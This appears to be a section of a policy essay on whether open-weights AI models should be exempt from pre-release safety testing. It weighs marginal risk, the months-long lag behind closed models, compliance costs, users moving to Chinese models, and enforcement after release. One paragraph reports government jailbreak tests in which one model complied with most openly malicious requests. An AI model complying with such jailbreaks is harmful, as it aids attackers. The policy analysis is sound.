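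An open model's marginal risk depends heavily on what counts as an existing tool. The Wilson Center argues that closed models already provide much of the same written help through their APIs. That is less true for a terrorist, who has to get past the filters and avoid being banned, than for a chemistry student with an ordinary question. Marginal risk should be measured against what a particular attacker could obtain, so the first open model to match the best closed ones can add a large risk even though it offers nothing new to a paying customer.

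The harm a release is responsible for also depends on how soon another laboratory would have published an equally capable model. If one would have done so six months later, the release that adds 50 units of harm a year is responsible for only about 25. But every laboratory can make this argument about its competitors. Two of them could each publish early because each expected the other to, and each would count only part of the harm.

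Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions to risk also accumulate. If a rule allowed every release with a marginal risk below 5 units, ten releases that each added 4 units would all pass, and together they would raise the harm from 40 units to 80. A regulator can prevent this by comparing every release with the tools available on a fixed date.

People who judge a new open model by its marginal risk, meaning only the risk it adds, should also count only the benefit it adds, not the entire value of open models. If the model matches one that start-ups can already download, it adds little benefit beyond perhaps a lower price or a more generous licence.

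### How far open models trail closed ones

Marginal risk depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones, and that lag has shrunk to months. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The Manhattan Institute reports the UK AI Security Institute's figures on hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The National Law Review gives two estimates by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

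| Who estimated it, and when | What they compared with the best closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Open models, depending on the task | About 5 to 22 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Open models on hacking tasks | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Chinese open models on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
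| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 | About 6 months |

These figures measure different things, so the table doesn't show a smooth decline. The GLM-5.2 figure uses the release date of an earlier American model. Closed developers also test models internally before selling them, so the lag behind the best existing model is probably longer. But when Kimi K3 appeared, it topped a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, though a good coding score doesn't prove equal ability at other tasks.

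Open models trail closed ones by about half a year, which makes it hard to defend a permanent exemption on the grounds that they are less capable. The capabilities that worry officials in today's closed models may be available for download by next summer. A capability threshold would also exempt weaker open models, but only until they caught up.

The lag does give governments some warning. If testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model, governments have perhaps four to seven months before an open model has it too. Companies can repair a lot of software in that time, especially if they can use the closed model to find the flaws. Nobody can count on developing, testing and manufacturing a vaccine that fast. An open release that trails the closed frontier is therefore less worrying for hacking than for biology, even with the same lag.

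Governments may be able to lengthen the lag by blocking distillation, which Amodei claims lets Chinese laboratories come within a few months of American ones. American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot denies it, and Just Security quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying the timing makes it unlikely that Fable 5 had any effect on Kimi K3. If Lambert is right, blocking distillation would delay open models by less than the officials hope.

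### Compliance costs and regulatory capture

Axios reports that David Sacks and other critics see a danger of regulatory capture, in which established companies use regulation as a barrier against competitors. Closed laboratories would benefit from greater scrutiny of open models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have been warning officials about those models, although OpenAI itself publishes weights and signed the July letter.

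The two companies don't want the same rules. Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required public reports and independent testing every six months, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. A few weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without these requirements. Anthropic's support for strict duties on itself is some evidence that it is sincere, but a rich company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more.

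Examining a proposed rule is more useful than examining the motives of those who propose it. A rule prone to regulatory capture would impose the same fixed costs on every developer, or let closed providers define good practice in a way that no open release could meet. Amodei's capability threshold would spare most small teams, and the open-weights developers above it would probably include Meta, Nvidia and Alibaba, which can pay for tests. OpenAI's attack on its own model, gpt-oss, gives a rough idea of the expense, because the company assumed an attacker with a computing budget of over $1 million. Spending $1 million on a similar test would add half a per cent to the cost of a $200 million model.

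Complying with safety requirements takes time as well as money. Models go out of date quickly, and if better ones replace a model after six months, a 30-day review would use up a sixth of its life. But if closed developers have to wait just as long, an open developer loses ground only to competitors who skip the review.

Uncertainty may hurt a company more than a fixed delay. Forlini writes that OpenAI had to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in late June, only weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market. A small developer without lobbyists would find such informal bargaining harder than a published test with a deadline. In this respect, a clear legal duty can be fairer to small companies than a voluntary system with unwritten requirements.

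An opinion article in the Washington Examiner objects to making developers "indefinitely liable" for what strangers build with their models. That objection is a good argument for ending developers' duties on a fixed date and basing liability on reasonable care. It doesn't support the article's other conclusion, that the government should never require permission before a release.

Compliance costs are therefore a reason to set a threshold that excludes small models and to publicly fund tests for developers just above it. They don't support exempting a model like Muse Spark Open, whose developer is one of the richest companies in the world.

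### Would users move to Chinese models?

Many users already use Chinese open-weights models. These models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 per cent for American ones, according to figures the Manhattan Institute cites. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, they handled 1.2 per cent of the text in late 2024 and nearly 30 per cent at times in 2025. The National Law Review puts the share of Chinese models there at roughly 61 per cent in mid-2026. OpenRouter's customers are probably more sensitive to price than most, so Chinese models' share of all AI use is likely smaller.

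American safety requirements can't explain this shift, because there was no federal duty to test models while it happened. The Manhattan Institute's explanation is that Chinese models are cheap and come out more often, and that 81 per cent of the large ones carry permissive standard licences, compared with 29 per cent of large American ones. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that people around the world will adopt the best models wherever they come from. An exemption from testing would not change any of these factors for an American company that publishes its weights late or under a restrictive licence.

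A costly American rule could still make the shift worse, and the shift may reduce safety. When CAISI tested models in 2025 with common jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. OpenAI's open gpt-oss resisted hijacking as well as or better than every DeepSeek model, so openness was not the cause of DeepSeek's weakness. A company that moved from gpt-oss to DeepSeek because of an American rule would have got a less secure product.

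How many users would have to move before the rule did more harm than good? Suppose, with invented numbers, that American open models cause 60 units of harm if nobody tests them and 10 if somebody does, while untested foreign models cause 80. If a share $d$ of users moves abroad because of the rule, the total harm is

$$10(1-d) + 80d,$$

which is greater than 60 only if $d$ is more than about 71 per cent. Even a large shift would leave the rule worthwhile.

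This calculation treats all users alike, which is reasonable for accidents and careless mistakes. But a terrorist would pick the most dangerous model available, and one terrorist is enough to cause a catastrophe. Testing an American model would therefore help much against catastrophic misuse only if the model would be more dangerous than those already on the internet, including Chinese ones. An exemption looks harmless while American open models are behind, but it would become reckless if they took the lead, as its supporters hope they will.

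A country can avoid part of the problem by applying its rules to foreign models too. Just Security proposes requiring all models, including Chinese ones, to pass safety tests before companies may offer them on the American market. China already makes developers submit models to its internet regulator before offering them to the public there, although the regulator checks mainly for forbidden content. American start-ups would lose access to any model that failed, while their foreign competitors could keep using it, but few models should fail.

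Chinese laboratories may also stop publishing their models' weights. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding AI models to the country's list of export-controlled technologies. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, exporters of any of the 40 listed technologies had to register immediately, before the ministries had finalized the rules. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off its open models but isn't doing so for now. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sees the free weights as a way to sell the products around them and make other countries dependent.

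The direct way to reduce dependence on Chinese models is to help other developers publish good ones. A government could pay for computing time or training data, or buy services built on domestic open models. This would make American models more attractive to users who are leaving for Chinese ones. An exemption would save a developer only the cost of testing, which is a tiny part of the total cost of a leading model.

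### Enforcement after release

The last general objection is that a government can't enforce its decision once the weights are in circulation. MacCarthy's answer is to enforce a ban through Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, but this works only if people can't easily do without them.

For the largest models that condition probably holds. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each they fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, so with chips that hold, say, 140 gigabytes, running the model takes at least

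$$\frac{2800}{140} = 20$$

chips. Few criminals own a machine like that, and a cloud company can ask who is renting one. The smallest open models run on a laptop, where no such company is involved. Intermediaries therefore have the most influence over the models that are most likely to be dangerous, at least until smaller models catch up with today's largest.

A host can't reliably recognise a banned model by comparing a file's hash with a list, because changing a single weight changes the hash. It would have to compare the weights themselves or the model's behaviour. This might be feasible, since checking each new upload against a handful of banned models is much less work than tracing the origins of everything on Hugging Face. A customer who encrypts the file before loading it onto a rented server would still be difficult to catch.

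MacCarthy admits that an American ban would not reach cloud companies abroad. He wants the United States to make safety testing a condition of access to its market, which would give it leverage in its talks with China. He thinks the August exemption gives that leverage away.

Export controls are another possible instrument. Khawam argues that they can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The June order against Anthropic worked because one company held the models and could turn them off, though it cut off every customer, including Americans. With open weights, a comparable order would have to come before publication. Afterwards the government can still control chips and large computers. A Commerce Department rule of 16 November 2026 covers some remote access to computing power in foreign data centres, according to Wiley Rein's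 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Such a rule might slow the training of the next model or make a very large one harder to run, but it would not affect a small model on a private machine.

Others expect less from export controls. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends abandoning controls that fail to achieve their aims and impose serious unintended costs. An earlier article in Just Security predicts that controls on open models would be porous. It recommends assessing each model's risk and choosing a suitable release method instead of trying to keep public information from particular people. Although the article criticizes regulation, its recommendation supports testing models before release.

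In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) goes further and argues that restrictions can make the risk harder to see. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, points out that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that advanced models need. Other countries depend heavily on models they can download. If governments restrict these models without offering a supervised alternative, he expects people to turn to informal copies, foreign clouds and providers outside Western rules, where auditors can see less than before.

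His evidence is mostly indirect. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions on technology they want, but not how many would look for a banned open model when a legal one was nearly as good, as is usually the case when the lag between models is short.

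Gomes would prefer monitored cloud computing with subsidised access, or chips that can verify and record what they are running. The chips would take years to replace existing hardware, and many people would object to a computer that reports on its owner. But his argument applies much more to bans than to tests. Testing a model before release reveals its risks, and if the model passes, nobody has a reason to work in secret.

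Weak enforcement is therefore another reason to test models before release. It is also a reason against expensive attempts to track down every copy afterwards, but a law could leave those out.

### Scheduled releases in exchange for antitrust protection

A Manhattan Institute plan would encourage open releases without exempting them from tests. American laboratories want to share information about attacks on their models and attempts to copy them. Their lawyers worry that such cooperation between competitors could violate antitrust law, and an article in Just Security reports that this uncertainty keeps researchers from contacting their counterparts at other companies. The plan would give laboratories legal protection for this cooperation. In return, laboratories that used the protection would publish capable open-weights models on a predictable schedule, after each model had passed an independent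 risk evaluation.

The institute supports open weights for the sake of competition and national influence, but it still makes release depend on the evaluation. Its plan offers developers a benefit in exchange for publishing their weights, which does more to increase the supply of open models than exempting developers from the evaluation would.

The plan also has weaknesses. Antitrust law exists to stop competitors from cooperating too closely, so the protection would have to cover only security. A fixed schedule pressures evaluators to approve a model on time. The institute itself says the range of suitable models may be narrow, because they must be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and of little use to anyone trying to copy the laboratory's best work.

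If Chinese open models trail the closed frontier by about six months, an American laboratory that published its year-old models would offer something worse than what people could already download. To compete, it would have to publish models less than six months old. It still earns money from those models, and testers have had the least time to study their dangers, at a time when attackers are catching up.
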